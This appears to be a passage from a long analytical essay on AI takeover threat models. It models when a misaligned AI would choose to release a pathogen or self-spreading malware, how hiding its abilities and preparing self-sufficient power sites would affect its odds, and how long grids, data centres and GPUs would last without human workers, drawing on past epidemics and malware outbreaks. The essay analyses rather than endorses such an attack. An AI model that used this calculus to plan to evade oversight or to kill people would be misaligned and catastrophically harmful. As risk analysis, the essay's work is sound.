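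An AI acts on its estimate of S, and some errors in that estimate are worse than others. Suppose h = 0.2 and the AI always believes its chances are twice what they are. It will still choose the same date, because doubling S leaves S'/S unchanged, but it will value the plan at 0.38 instead of 0.19 and so reject offers that it ought to accept. An AI makes a more dangerous mistake if it believes that it already has an even chance, rising to certainty over the same ten years. It then thinks that S is growing by only 10% a year, which is less than the hazard, so it acts at once, when its real chance is 2%. An AI that overlooked its dependence on the people who run power stations would make the same mistake in a more extreme form.

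When many AIs each estimate how long they need to prepare, the one with the lowest estimate attacks first. In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, the blogger titotal (2024) simulated 1,000 malevolent AIs that each guessed how many years of preparation they needed. They needed ten years, and their guesses averaged ten with a standard deviation of two. The first attack most often came after about 3.8 years. With ten AIs, it came after about 7.5 years, and the first attacker had a decent chance of having prepared for long enough only when there were three AIs. In a second version, where better models arrived over five years, the median first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years premature.

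These simulations treat the errors as independent. A thousand copies of one model would probably share many of their mistakes, and so behave more like a handful of separate forecasters. titotal also expects premature attacks to serve as warnings, after which people would clamp down. That is a reasonable hope for an attempted bank hack, but a replicator can go on spreading after the AI that released it has failed, so a great many people might die in the attack that serves as the warning.

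### If investigators trace the release

The formula leaves out the chance that survivors trace the release to the AI and shut it down. A 50% chance of this would halve V at every date. The best time to release would stay the same, but an AI that was getting better at hiding would have a further reason to wait. Being traced would matter most if the destruction was only partial, because organised survivors could still switch off a data centre.

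titotal suggests that one exposed attack might lead other AIs to launch several more because they expect a crackdown. If a crackdown raised their hazard from 0.2 to 5 a year, AIs that had planned to wait almost five years would do best to act immediately, if they acted at all.

### If the release stops the AI's own progress

In the formula, S stops growing on the day of the release. Critics of the dependence argument say that the AI could finish building what it needs afterwards. If its robots and stockpiles kept S growing at the same pace for two more years, the best time for a release at h = 0.2 would come two years earlier, at 2.8 years, and the plan would be worth 0.28 instead of 0.19. A release that also wrecked robots and power stations would have the opposite effect, because it would lower S below the level the AI had already reached.

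An AI might instead use partial destruction to gain time, hoping to hamper the people who would shut it down while it becomes self-sufficient. Suppose an immediate release cut h from 0.2 to 0.05, but also cut the growth of S to a quarter of its previous rate. The AI would then need about 19 years instead of 4.8, and its plan would still be worth 0.19. It gains only if the release slows its opponents more than it slows its own progress, and a pathogen is a bad tool for that because it is indiscriminate. If S stopped growing altogether, the AI would stay at 0.02 however safe it was.

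### What the model leaves out

Nobody has measured S or h, and the straight line isn't based on any forecast of when AI could do without human workers. The two also influence each other. People who saw an AI becoming self-sufficient might rush to stop it, which would raise h. Mohseni shows that if people would halt a highly capable AI, such an AI may do best to hide its ability, whether or not it is aligned. Saklakov adds that people who expect an AI to gain by fighting have reason to shut it down first, and when the AI expects this, its hazard rises further.

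The worked model also leaves out impatience. An AI that discounted the future would want to act sooner if it acted at all, but it would also care more about what it gets now by cooperating. In Saklakov's model, an AI that values each step half as much as the one before never attacks, even when attacking carries no penalty and the AI faces a 50% chance of shutdown at each step.

The model also does not cover an AI whose goal does not require its survival. For that AI, 1 would replace S in the formula, so it would gain nothing by waiting to become self-sufficient, and any hazard would be a reason to act immediately.

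## Engineering estimates of how long power and computing last without workers

The worked model used an invented 2% chance that an AI could sustain itself if it released a replicator today. The real chance depends partly on how long machinery runs without workers. If every technician, power-station operator and fuel driver stopped coming to work tomorrow, a data centre would keep running for a while, and engineers have measured or estimated how long most of its parts last. This is an extreme case, because few disasters would remove every worker at once.

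In an online exchange, Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher who writes about AI, rejected an argument much like Heninger's for AI Impacts. He thinks the electricity supply would last quite a while, especially with nobody left to use it. He says solar panels and radioisotope generators, which turn the heat of decaying radioactive material into electricity, would last indefinitely, and nuclear and hydroelectric plants could run by themselves for weeks or months. He adds that AIs could prepare by stockpiling energy, or take over the computers that control the grid and carry out an orderly shutdown of whatever they didn't need. In his view, they would need only one working site to rebuild from.

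The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Branwen's opponent had written that the power would fail "soon after" the deaths, but explained that he meant days or weeks and agreed that months were also plausible. Branwen did not think that killing everyone would be an AI's best plan. They still disagree about how long each part of the system would last and whether an AI could use that time.

### Backup generators and fuel

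When the grid fails, batteries power a data centre for the few minutes its generators need to start. Uptime Institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026) notes that most operators rely on diesel generators. The trade magazine Mission Critical reports that the institute's certification standard for data centres requires enough fuel on site to run the full load for at least 12 hours. An AI that switched off nine tenths of its servers could stretch 12 hours of fuel towards five days, but would fall short because a lightly loaded engine burns more fuel per unit of electricity.

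Even with a larger fuel tank, a site's generators would eventually break down. Marqusee and Stringer (2023), in *Distributed Energy Resource (DER) Reliability for Backup Electric Power Systems*, combined failure records from several thousand generator-years. They recommend assuming that a well-maintained diesel generator runs for an average of 1,100 hours, or about 46 days, before it fails, and has a 73% chance of lasting two weeks. A group of 147 neglected generators in Hong Kong averaged 61 hours. Generators at an abandoned data centre would start out closer to the 1,100-hour average but would get no oil changes.

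*Impact of Emergency Diesel Generator Reliability on Microgrids and Building-Tied Systems*, a study from the same American energy laboratory, estimates that a networked group of generators has at least a 93% chance of powering all its buildings for two weeks, compared with 20% or less if each building relies on its own generator. But adding generators does not increase the fuel supply. Even with refineries open and drivers at work, conflict in the Middle East had raised diesel prices by up to 40% in the United States and up to 80% elsewhere by April 2026, according to the Uptime Institute. Without deliveries, an ordinary data centre can run on diesel for between half a day and a couple of weeks, depending mostly on the size of its tanks and how many servers it turns off.

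### Balancing the grid

The generators matter only once the grid has failed, so an estimate must also include how long the grid would keep running without staff. A grid stores very little electricity, so power stations must match demand from moment to moment. Operators must also keep the voltage within narrow limits across thousands of kilometres of line.

*When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails*, from the question-and-answer column The Straight Dope, answers a reader who asked how long he would have power if most people turned into zombies. Una, who wrote the answer, had spent many months in power-station control rooms and consulted nuclear operators and gas experts. Una guessed that a sudden loss of staff would cause scattered blackouts within 4 to 6 hours, make the system unstable within 12, and leave most of the United States and Canada without power within 24.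 After a week, only a few abandoned sites would still be producing power. The column is informal and dates from some time after the North American blackout of August 2003, so its figures are rough, and automation has improved since.

Still, the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal gives little reason to think that an empty grid would do much better. Both countries' grids were fully staffed when they collapsed on 28 April. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that the cascade took about 90 seconds and that restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. The expert panel convened by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's grid operators, blamed many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generators that disconnected. The cascade left little time for human intervention, so more staff might not have prevented the collapse. But people restored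 the power, and an empty grid that failed in the same way would stay down unless something else could restart it.

Branwen's point about missing demand is partly right, because fuel and water would last longer with fewer users. But much of the demand would take time to disappear, since heaters and refrigerators keep running after their owners die. A large fall in demand also tends to push up the voltage on long lines, because they carry little current, and operators have to switch equipment in or out to hold it down. IENE's *Iberian Blackout Was First Known Caused by Excessive Voltage, Report Says* (2025) shows that high voltage can bring down a whole grid. The Iberian collapse didn't start with a sudden loss of customers, so it is only indirect evidence against assuming that an unused grid is safe.

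An AI that controlled the grid's computers might keep the power on longer than in Una's zombie scenario. During the 2003 blackout, operators isolated a section of the grid in western New York that was still supplying nearly 6,000 megawatts, and later used it to restart the rest. Una thinks that utilities with enough warning could keep such islands running for months by cutting off most customers and disabling less important alarms. Branwen suggests that an AI could attempt this remotely, which would work only if the control systems still functioned and no line needed a repair crew. Releasing self-spreading malware could undermine this plan, because the malware might disable those control systems.

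### Power stations with nobody in them

If the AI could isolate one power station and its own data centre from the failing grid, how long that station could run would matter more than how long the grid lasted. The first five rows of the table are Una's estimates. The last two follow from failure rates in Marqusee and Stringer, which assume good maintenance beforehand.

| Source of power | Time with nobody there | What would stop it |
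|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12 to 18 hours | An unanswered alarm, or coal that nobody moves |
| Gas, combined-cycle | A day or two | More controls and moving parts that need attention |
| Gas, simple turbine | Up to about 3 days | Loss of pressure in the pipeline |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | Any event that requires an operator |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Equipment failure; the water may last for months |
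| One wind turbine | About 10 months on average | Failure of the gearbox, rotor, electronics or other parts |
| Solar farm | About a year until half its output is gone | Failed inverters |

Coal stations store the most fuel but are the least able to use it without workers. A typical station keeps 45 to 60 days' worth in an outdoor pile, but workers have to bulldoze it onto a conveyor, and the bunkers inside hold only 8 to 24 hours' supply or slightly more. Control-room operators also get an alarm that needs a response every one to three hours.

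Gas turbines need much less attention. Una worked at a plant that ran practically unattended for three days at a time. But gas arrives by pipeline, and the experts Una asked expected most pipelines to keep their pressure for only one to three days without people. A data centre with its own gas turbine would therefore not need the electricity grid but would still depend on the gas network. The turbine itself could last much longer, since Marqusee and Stringer give large ones an average of 3,250 hours (about four and a half months) between failures.

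Branwen's claim about nuclear plants looks too generous. A reactor can go about 500 days between refuellings, but the two operators who spoke to Una expected an unattended one to run for a few days, perhaps a week. Most reactors also shut down when they lose their connection to the outside grid, which in Una's timeline happens on the first day. Branwen mentions a data centre that Amazon wired directly to a nuclear plant, and asks why an AI there would care about the rest of the grid. It might not, but it would still depend on the reactor's crew. Una thinks a reactor could run for a year or more if its crew were willing to stay.

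Una's estimate for hydroelectric plants is better supported. These plants have few controls, their reservoirs hold weeks or months of water, and he expects most of those in good condition to run for days or weeks without workers. A small data centre beside a dam is probably the best existing site for an AI that had lost its workers and made no preparations.

Solar panels do last for decades, as Branwen says, but a solar farm also needs inverters, which turn the panels' direct current into the alternating current that other equipment uses. Marqusee and Stringer put the failure rate of a large central inverter and its junction box at about 77 per million hours, and everything else in line with it at about 1 per million. If nobody repairs anything, the share of output left after t hours is roughly

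e^(−0.000078t),

which falls to one half after about 8,900 hours, or one year. Published estimates of inverter reliability vary so widely that the answer could be anywhere from seven months to five years. Marqusee and Stringer meant their figures for outages of up to two weeks, so a calculation over a year assumes that the failure rate stays constant and that nothing else goes wrong, such as a storm or a growth of weeds over the panels.

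A solar farm also has to be able to run without the grid. Marqusee and Stringer point out that systems outside a microgrid, a small network that can supply itself, automatically shut off during a blackout. The AI would also need batteries for the night. pv magazine's *Solar-plus-storage outperforms diesel in US military survival analysis* (2023) reports that solar with two weeks of storage had a better than 95% chance of surviving a 14-day outage, compared with about 80% for diesel. Few sites have that much storage. A typical radioisotope generator built for spacecraft yields at most a few hundred watts, less than one high-end GPU draws.

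An AI that relied on the ordinary grid would probably lose power within days, as Heninger's argument requires. One that had quietly acquired a solar farm, a large battery and a suitable network could have power for a year or more. Branwen's reply works best for the second AI, and building such a site would not require harming anyone.

### Cooling and networks

A data centre can fail from overheating even when it has electricity. *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours* (2023), by the database consultant Brent Ozar, gives the timeline of such a failure at a Microsoft data centre in Sydney. The voltage on a utility line dipped at 08:41 on 30 August 2023, but the power was hardly interrupted. Two minutes later, five chillers, which cool the water used to cool the servers, had failed to restart. At 11:34 staff decided to shut down the equipment in two halls.

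iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus* explains why a brief dip did so much damage. Only one of the two standby chillers worked. The three people on site followed the emergency procedure but could not restart the others in time, and the water then became too hot for a manual restart. Turning off servers let it cool down again. By then the heat had damaged some storage hardware, and technicians had to pull out components and reseat them one at a time to find the faulty ones. Microsoft temporarily raised the team from three to seven, although iTnews also blames the chillers, whose pumps had not received the signal to start.

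An empty data centre could fail in the same way after the first disturbance on the line. The AI's one good defence would be to turn off most of its servers before the water gets hot and run the rest with plenty of spare cooling. Better automation would also help. But if a pump seized, or a chiller tripped in a way that software could not reset, the AI would have to rely on the remaining cooling.

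The network inside the building is a much smaller risk. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites production figures from the Chinese company Alibaba, where 0.057% of the links between servers and their nearest switches fail each month, and 0.051% of those switches crash or suffer critical errors, which is less than 1% a year in each case. These rates cause trouble when thousands of GPUs have to work in step, because one fault can stop the whole job. An AI that had spare machines and was trying only to stay running could tolerate them.

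### How fast the chips would fail

Suppose that power and cooling held out. The chips would then set the limit, and Meta's records make it possible to estimate how quickly a fleet shrinks if nobody replaces anything. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists every unexpected interruption during 54 days of training a large language model on about 16,000 GPUs. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, and faults in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory mounted beside the processor, caused another 72. If each of these 220 faults had permanently killed one GPU, the yearly rate would be

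(220 / 16,000) × (365 / 54) ≈ 0.093,

or about 9.3% of the fleet. At a constant rate r, the share still working after t years is e^(−rt), and half the fleet is gone when t = 0.693/r. Here that takes about 7.5 years. The percentages printed in the same list imply 126 faulty GPUs rather than 148, which would make it a little over eight.

Those data are from 2024, and Meta has since published newer ones. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. Of 678 interruptions, 155 came from high-bandwidth memory and 50 from faulty GPU computation. If each of these faults counts as a lost GPU, and each server has the usual eight GPUs, 3.2% of the GPUs would be lost a year and half the fleet would last about 22 years. The team attributes the improvement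 in GPU computation partly to isolating malfunctioning GPUs. However, it also reports a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, nearly three times the rate per GPU. With the same mix of faults, the time until half the fleet is lost falls back to about eight years.

| Data and assumption | Losses per unit per year | Half gone after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 run; each fault kills one GPU | 0.093 | 7.5 years |
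| Newer Meta job on 32,000 GPUs; each fault kills one GPU | 0.032 | 22 years |
| Meta's rate at 100,000 GPUs; same mix of faults | 0.088 | 7.9 years |
| Llama 3 run; each fault disables a server of eight GPUs | 0.74 | 11 months |

The last row shows how much depends on repair. When a GPU fails at Meta, automatic systems can take the whole server out of service and move the work to a spare, which is why only three of the Llama 3 interruptions needed significant manual work. Somebody still has to repair the server later. If nobody did, and the software could not keep using the seven good GPUs in a server with one bad one, the fleet would halve in less than a year. An AI that controlled the software could probably use many of those good GPUs, so the true figure for an abandoned fleet should lie between the first row and the last.

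Many faults do no permanent damage. A reboot usually fixes a crashed operating system, and it clears some memory errors. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations to seven machines, so a count of interruptions can greatly exceed the number of broken parts. Failed cables, drives, fans and power supplies are easy to replace, but only if someone is on site with a spare. Even a human crew can't repair a dead processor or memory stack on site, and would normally swap the whole module. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM found hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in its AI clusters, and that many of these failures needed the vendor. If those percentages refer to servers and the vendor never came, half the servers would be out of action in 14 to 34 months.

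The five to seven years in the AI Impacts post is thus a reasonable figure, perhaps slightly low for single chips and high for servers that nobody repairs. The 22-year result is less reliable than the others because it assumes that old chips fail no more often than new ones. Most equipment fails faster near the end of its life, and nobody has run a fleet of modern AI chips for two decades. Newer designs are not always more reliable. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, memory errors occur 3.2 times as often on Nvidia's H100 as on the older A100.

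But an AI would not need to keep half its chips. If it could run on 2,000 of the 16,000 in the example, the fleet could halve three times before it had too few, which would take about 22 years at the Llama 3 rate. It could also leave most of the chips switched off as spares. Branwen thinks that unused semiconductors last for decades, but Meta's data cannot test this because all the chips in them were working hard. Branwen also points to the millions of new chips in warehouses and in transit. These surely exist, but they would help only if something could fetch, unpack and install them.

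### Why new chips are harder

Keeping a chip running takes electricity, cooling and an occasional spare part, while making one takes an industry spread over several continents. Nvidia designs its GPUs in the United States, and TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones in Taiwan. TSMC prints the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells these machines, and it depends on Zeiss in Germany for the mirrors. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. This memory failed more often than any other part in Meta's newer data, so the component that an AI would most need to replace is among the hardest to make.

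Japanese firms supply a large share of the silicon wafers and much of the photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that carries the pattern onto the silicon. A chip factory also needs specialised gases, acids, polishing compounds and a constant flow of extremely pure water. Some of these materials spoil within months, so a stockpile would not keep a factory going for long. Each supplier also depends on other suppliers for valves, filters, lasers and ceramic parts. The machines need regular service, often from their manufacturer's own engineers, whose knowledge is largely unwritten.

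A supply chain that needs many inputs is fragile even if each one is fairly safe. Suppose a factory needs 50 specialised inputs and, after a catastrophe, the AI has a 98% chance of securing each, independently of the rest. Its chance of securing all 50 is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The numbers are invented, and a resourceful AI could find substitutes for some inputs. But the failures would hardly be independent, because one pandemic would hit all the suppliers and one grid failure would stop many of them on the same day.

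An AI might make do with older chips. These do not require ASML's most advanced machines, and far more factories can make them. They do less computing per watt, a serious drawback for an AI powered by a shrinking solar farm, but they might be good enough to run control systems and robots while it rebuilt the rest. The AI would have less to rebuild, but even an older factory needs wafers, chemicals, pure water and steady power.

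### Survival at one site and growth

Branwen's claim that AIs need only one working site is plausible as a claim about survival. A single data centre might run for years after the grid failed if it had a dam or a solar farm, generous cooling, spare parts and some means of installing them. Its owner would need to have arranged most of this beforehand. An AI running in an ordinary rented data centre when it released a pathogen would have little more than the diesel stored for the backup generators.

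Most of the goals that make people fear a misaligned AI involve growth, but a site that relies on salvaged hardware has a limited stock of chips that shrinks every year. Branwen's opponent assumed he would have 10,000 robots and still thought it would be hard to survive for more than a few years and eventually build new GPUs. Branwen replied that the AIs could use all the existing machines on the planet and would not need to make chips for a long time, perhaps a century.

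Better software could also substitute for new hardware. If the AI halved the computing it needed for a given task every year while losing 9.3% of its chips, it could do about 1.8 times as much work each year as the year before. That might sustain it through several years of rebuilding, though nobody knows how long such improvement could continue on a fixed set of machines. But better software would not repair the inverters, pumps and chillers those machines need. At the failure rates above, an unattended solar farm would produce only a quarter of its original output after two years.

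## What past epidemics and malware outbreaks did to infrastructure

Several epidemics of the industrial age have kept a large share of workers at home for weeks, but none has emptied power stations and data centres. Malware outbreaks have stopped whole companies within hours. In nearly every case, services came back because people restored them. An AI judging its own chances from this history would have to consider who those people were and what they still had to work with.

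### Telephones and coal in 1918

The influenza pandemic of 1918 is the deadliest to have struck a society with modern infrastructure. In Jacksonville, Florida, the telephone company had 191 operators, who connected calls by hand. According to the Associated Press (2018), 64 of them were sick by 7 October, 83 were absent on 9 October, and 95 were absent on 10 October. The acting manager placed newspaper advertisements begging customers to make only necessary calls and experienced operators to volunteer, which a few did. More than half of the city's streetcar operators fell ill, and dairies cut back their deliveries. The city reported well over 400 deaths that month in a population of about 90,000, so influenza killed about one resident in 200, while half of the telephone operators were absent on the worst of those days.

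Nationally, too, many more workers missed work than died. Velde (2020), in *What Happened to the US Economy During the 1918 Influenza Pandemic?*, estimates that influenza and pneumonia killed 300,000 more Americans aged 20 to 60 than usual in 1918, or 0.77% of the labour force. Most patients had a fever for three to five days and then recovered.

Coal mining has the best records, because mine operators told the government every week how much output they had lost and why. Losses from labour shortages rose sharply in October 1918, peaked in mid-November and returned to their August level by mid-January. At the worst point, Pennsylvania was losing 250,000 to 300,000 tons of anthracite a week, and some mines closed. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City reported that men who returned to work could not do their jobs as well as before. Industrial output fell 20% between July 1918 and January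 1919 and then rebounded almost at once, though Velde attributes most of that recession to the end of the war.

The war took far more workers than influenza did, and industry kept going. By November 1918 the draft had removed nearly 4.2 million men from civilian life, about a tenth of the workforce and about fourteen times the number of excess influenza deaths among working-age adults. But the draft was spread over a year and a half, and draft boards could defer men whose jobs were essential. Losing as many workers to an epidemic would be harder to absorb, because they would be lost faster and with no exemptions for essential jobs.

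### Grid operators, hospitals and chip factories, 2020 to 2022

COVID-19 kept fewer people from work at any one time than the 1918 influenza did in the worst-hit places. In January 2022, when Omicron was spreading fastest, about 3.6 million employed Americans, between 2% and 3% of the total, were off sick during the week of the official survey. Absence was much higher at some workplaces. About 3,000 United Airlines employees, roughly 4% of its workforce, had the virus at one point that month, but nearly a third of its staff at Newark airport called in sick on a single day. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights that winter. In England, health service staff lost 6.7% of their working time to sickness in January 2022, and the armed forces sent people to help in London's hospitals.

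Electricity supply held up much better, partly because grid operators took unusual precautions. Greentech Media's *New York’s Coronavirus Threat Pushes Grid Operators to Work and Live* explains why New York could not easily hire replacements. The job takes months of training on software that updates tens of thousands of data points every six seconds, and many operators previously did work such as running nuclear submarine reactors.

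On 23 March 2020, 37 employees of New York's grid operator moved into trailers at its two control centres and stayed for eight weeks, according to NYISO's *Keeping the Lights on in Unprecedented Times* (2026). The group, all volunteers, consisted of 31 operators, two managers, two facilities workers and two caterers. A hospital tested them beforehand. The night shift lived at one centre and the day shift at the other, and a facilities team brought supplies. Problems with food deliveries left them eating frozen pot pies and macaroni for the first few days.

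The arrangement worked, but it depended on a hospital, a food supply and a facilities team outside the gates. A similar camp at an AI's data centre would need the same support, so the AI could not keep 37 technicians healthy and fed if the surrounding town had stopped functioning.

New York's operators also had to deal with the high voltage that comes with low demand. Demand typically fell by 10% worldwide during the lockdowns, according to EPRI's *The Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19) Pandemic, Generation Plant Lessons Learned, and Utility Response* (2020), and NYISO notes that its control room operators had to shift their attention to keeping the voltage within safe limits. If demand fell much further, that would be hard to do with nobody in the control room.

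During Shanghai's lockdown in spring 2022, some of the city's chip factories also kept running by having workers sleep on site. Packaging and testing plants, which need more workers, had more trouble. In 2021, outbreaks and restrictions in Malaysia interrupted chip packaging and contributed to shortages that idled car factories on other continents. Customers felt the effects for months, even though none of these plants permanently lost many workers.

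### The absences that utilities plan for

Utilities had planned for more staff absence than most of them experienced. IESO's *Ontario Pandemic Influenza Plan for Continuity of Electricity Operations* (2020) sets out three cases for companies on Ontario's grid to prepare for. Staff absence peaks at 20%, 30% or 40% for one week, depending on the case, and is half that rate for the rest of the wave. Planners expect fewer than 1% of the general population to die and tell companies that deaths at this level need no additional planning.

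That is sensible for influenza, as a rough calculation shows. If a wave lasts eight weeks, the worst of the three cases costs each worker on average

0.4 + (7 × 0.2) = 1.8 weeks of work.

If 1% of the staff died and nobody replaced them, the company would lose 0.01 weeks of work per original worker each week and would take 180 weeks, or about three and a half years, to reach the same loss. If 30% died, it would reach that loss in six weeks, and the losses would continue until trained replacements took over. Influenza plans are therefore a poor guide to a pathogen that kills a large part of the workforce.

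The plans also assume that staff absences will end before the postponed work becomes urgent. A short-staffed company can delay inspections and routine repairs for a while, but NERC (2009), which sets reliability standards for North American grids, warned that companies cannot defer maintenance indefinitely. Equipment that can run through a two-month wave without servicing might fail if the wave lasted two years.

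### Illness, fear and family duties

Workers may be absent because they are dead or ill, looking after somebody, or afraid of catching the disease. The reason matters to anyone who needs the work done, since workers who die are lost permanently, while frightened workers may return if the workplace becomes safer.

Historical counts seldom separate these causes. Korn Ferry writes that thousands of telephone operators got sick in 1918 and that many thousands more stayed away from the crowded switchboards to avoid infection. The Richmond Fed mentions cities where callers could use the telephone only in emergencies, and where police officers and refuse collectors were too sick to work. In Velde's coal data, states with more deaths generally lost more output to labour shortages, but the loss at a given death rate differed markedly from state to state.

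The clearest example of the damage done by fear comes from farming. During the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, Liberia's rice yields fell by 12% nationally and by up to 25% in the worst-affected districts. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues, 2025) cites research that attributes this largely to fear of infection. Ebola killed about 4,800 people in Liberia, or roughly 0.1% of the population, so deaths could explain only a small part of the lost harvest.

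A Columbia University survey of more than 1,100 essential workers in New York, from six occupational groups, had a similar result. More than half said they might stay away from work during a serious pandemic even if they were healthy (Medical Xpress, *Less than half of essential workers willing to report to work*, 2010). The survey measured intentions, and most essential workers did turn up in 2020. But COVID-19 killed a far smaller share of the people it infected than Ebola did, so we can't be sure from 2020 what they would do in a much deadlier pandemic.

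An AI that planned on partial destruction could therefore badly underestimate the risk to itself if it counted only deaths. A pathogen that killed 2% of the population might keep half of the repair crews at home. Most of those workers would still be alive and might return after a few months, or in exchange for better protection and pay, but the AI would have to keep running until they did.

Mulhall and colleagues study how a country might keep such workers on the job in an extreme pandemic, one that is both very contagious and very lethal. Disposable masks would not protect them well enough. The United States may have as many as 45 million workers society could not do without, but private companies, the largest source of suitable reusable respirators, have only about 4.8 million. They conclude that supply would fall far short of need during the first three months, and that failures in one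 sector could spread to others. They recommend planning to house key workers on site, as New York did for its grid operators. Such measures would protect people, but they would also benefit an AI that depended on the same workers.

In a study described by Deccan Herald, EcoHealth Alliance, a research group in New York, considered worker absences averaging 20% over at least two years in the United States. The researchers called starvation a real threat in an extended pandemic but found it very hard to predict when and where it would start.

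### From the Morris worm to NotPetya

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the first worm to cause widespread trouble on the internet. It spread much faster than he had expected. It destroyed no files but overloaded the computers it reached. A friend sent out an anonymous apology on his behalf, with instructions for stopping the worm, but by then so many sites had slowed down or disconnected that hardly anybody saw the message in time.

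| Outbreak | Reach | Estimated cost | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | Perhaps 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet | $100,000 to $10 million | A few days |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | More than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries | Up to about $4 billion | Days for most victims, weeks for some |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Companies in at least a dozen countries | More than $10 billion | Ten days for Maersk's main systems, months for some companies |
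| npm package worms, 2025 | Several hundred software packages in each of two waves | No reliable figure | Days to remove the packages, longer to replace stolen passwords |

WannaCry locked the files on victims' computers and demanded a ransom. It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital and other health trusts in England, which cancelled about 19,000 appointments. It also stopped production at several Renault car plants. A security researcher halted most of the spread on the first day. The American government later blamed North Korea, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018).

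The following year, in August 2018, a variant of WannaCry got into TSMC's chip factories in Taiwan and stopped many of the machines. Engineers had about 80% of the affected equipment working again within two days, and TSMC expected the incident to cost about 3% of its revenue for the quarter. So malware can stop the most advanced chip factories, but a full staff of engineers can restart them within days.

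NotPetya, which appeared on 27 June 2017, did much more damage. It looked like ransomware, but Dark Reading's *White House* explains that its real purpose was to destroy data, and victims could not recover their files. Most victims were Ukrainian businesses and infrastructure providers. *NotPetya (2017)*, from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research centre in Estonia, gives the $10 billion estimate and reports that the radiation monitoring system at the Chernobyl nuclear plant went offline, so staff took readings by hand. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a much lower total of $1.2 billion, but that covered only companies that had reported losses and was still rising.

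Two of the largest victims had no connection to Ukraine's government. The drug company Merck shut down production and had to borrow vaccines from the American emergency stockpile. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, spent up to $300 million, according to Fortune (2018), and replaced tens of thousands of PCs and servers. Its technicians were able to rebuild the main systems in ten days partly because a power cut in Ghana had kept one office's server offline during the attack, which preserved the only clean copy of some essential records. Employees carried the data to Britain on a hard disk.

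In February 2018 Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military for the attack. The White House described it as part of an effort to destabilise Ukraine (Reuters, 2018). Russia denied responsibility and noted that the malware had also infected Russian computers. The victims did include Rosneft, Russia's largest oil company, and the metals manufacturer Evraz. The Russian state agency TASS counts dozens of affected energy, telecommunications and financial companies across Russia and Ukraine.

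The damage NotPetya did in Russia is weak evidence that Russia didn't release it, because whoever released it could not fully control where it went. CCDCOE thinks the malware was meant to spread only through internal networks, probably to keep it more targeted. But it spread around the world through the internal networks of multinational companies with offices in Ukraine. If the British and American attribution is correct, Russia had a skilled cyber force and still hit a Russian oil company while trying to harm Ukraine.

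The harm to Russia was bearable, however. Rosneft switched to a backup system and said that oil production had continued. An AI could expect to recover as easily from an accidental infection only if it also had backups and engineers willing to restore it.

More recent worms have spread through shared software packages. In September 2025, a worm nicknamed Shai-Hulud infected several hundred packages on npm, the main public library of JavaScript code, and stole passwords and access keys from developers. A second wave in November could also delete developers' files, and other self-spreading attacks on packages followed in 2026. These attacks have had little known effect on power, hospitals or transport. But AI companies also build their systems from public packages, and a worm in one of those would be much closer to the machines that run AI models than an infection in a shipping office.

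### Rebuilding after malware and after disease

Victims of malware have usually been able to recover because the hardware nearly always survives, and technicians with enough time can reinstall the software from a clean copy. An AI that lost every copy of its weights could not be restored, even if all the hardware still worked. WannaCry and NotPetya attacked Windows computers, while most large AI models run on Linux servers, so neither outbreak is direct evidence of how an AI data centre would fare.

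During recovery, people also decide what to reinstall. Maersk's technicians wanted to restore their old systems, but people rebuilding a data centre after an AI released a worm would have strong reason not to reinstall that AI if they knew or suspected it was responsible.

An epidemic leaves machines intact, and in 1918 and 2020 people could run them again because almost all the absent workers recovered or stopped being afraid. If an epidemic killed many grid operators, they would be harder to replace than computers destroyed by malware. A company can order 45,000 new PCs, but new operators need years to gain the same experience, and the people who would train them may be among the dead.

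In past epidemics and malware outbreaks, people could also rely on what the outbreak had not damaged. During a malware outbreak, Chernobyl's staff could measure radiation by hand because they were healthy. In 2020, millions of office workers could do their jobs from home because the networks were working. A disaster that harmed both people and networks would be worse than the records of separate outbreaks suggest. An AI could cause one unintentionally, for example if a pandemic it released kept away the technicians who would normally contain an ordinary malware outbreak.

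### How far the record stretches

No modern society has lost most of its skilled workers. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, and European societies survived, but most of the survivors could already do the farm work that fed everybody. A power grid depends on much smaller groups of specialists.

This makes it risky to extend the figures for moderate absence in a straight line. Suppose a grid needs 50 different teams of four specialists, and each specialist has the same chance of being absent, independently of the others. With 20% absent, the chance that at least one team is missing completely is

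1 − (1 − 0.2^4)^50,

or about 8%. With 40% absent it is about 73%, and with 60% it is practically certain. The team sizes are invented, and real absences cluster because colleagues infect each other. But a grid that coped well with 20% absence could fail at 40%, and its good performance at 20% would have given little warning.

Extrapolating to longer disruptions is just as hard. Jacksonville's worst month was over by November, and New York's operators went home after eight weeks. Over such short periods, a company can rely on stockpiles, overtime, postponed repairs and help from less badly hit places. Each of these would run short in a long global disaster, and there are no data on a permanent loss of workers.

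An AI trained on text would have read many accounts of grids that stayed on through a pandemic and companies that recovered from malware, but none of a modern grid that permanently lost half its engineers, because that has never happened. If it estimated its chances from these cases, it would probably expect more help from the survivors than they could give.

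## Governments and groups that weighed contagious weapons

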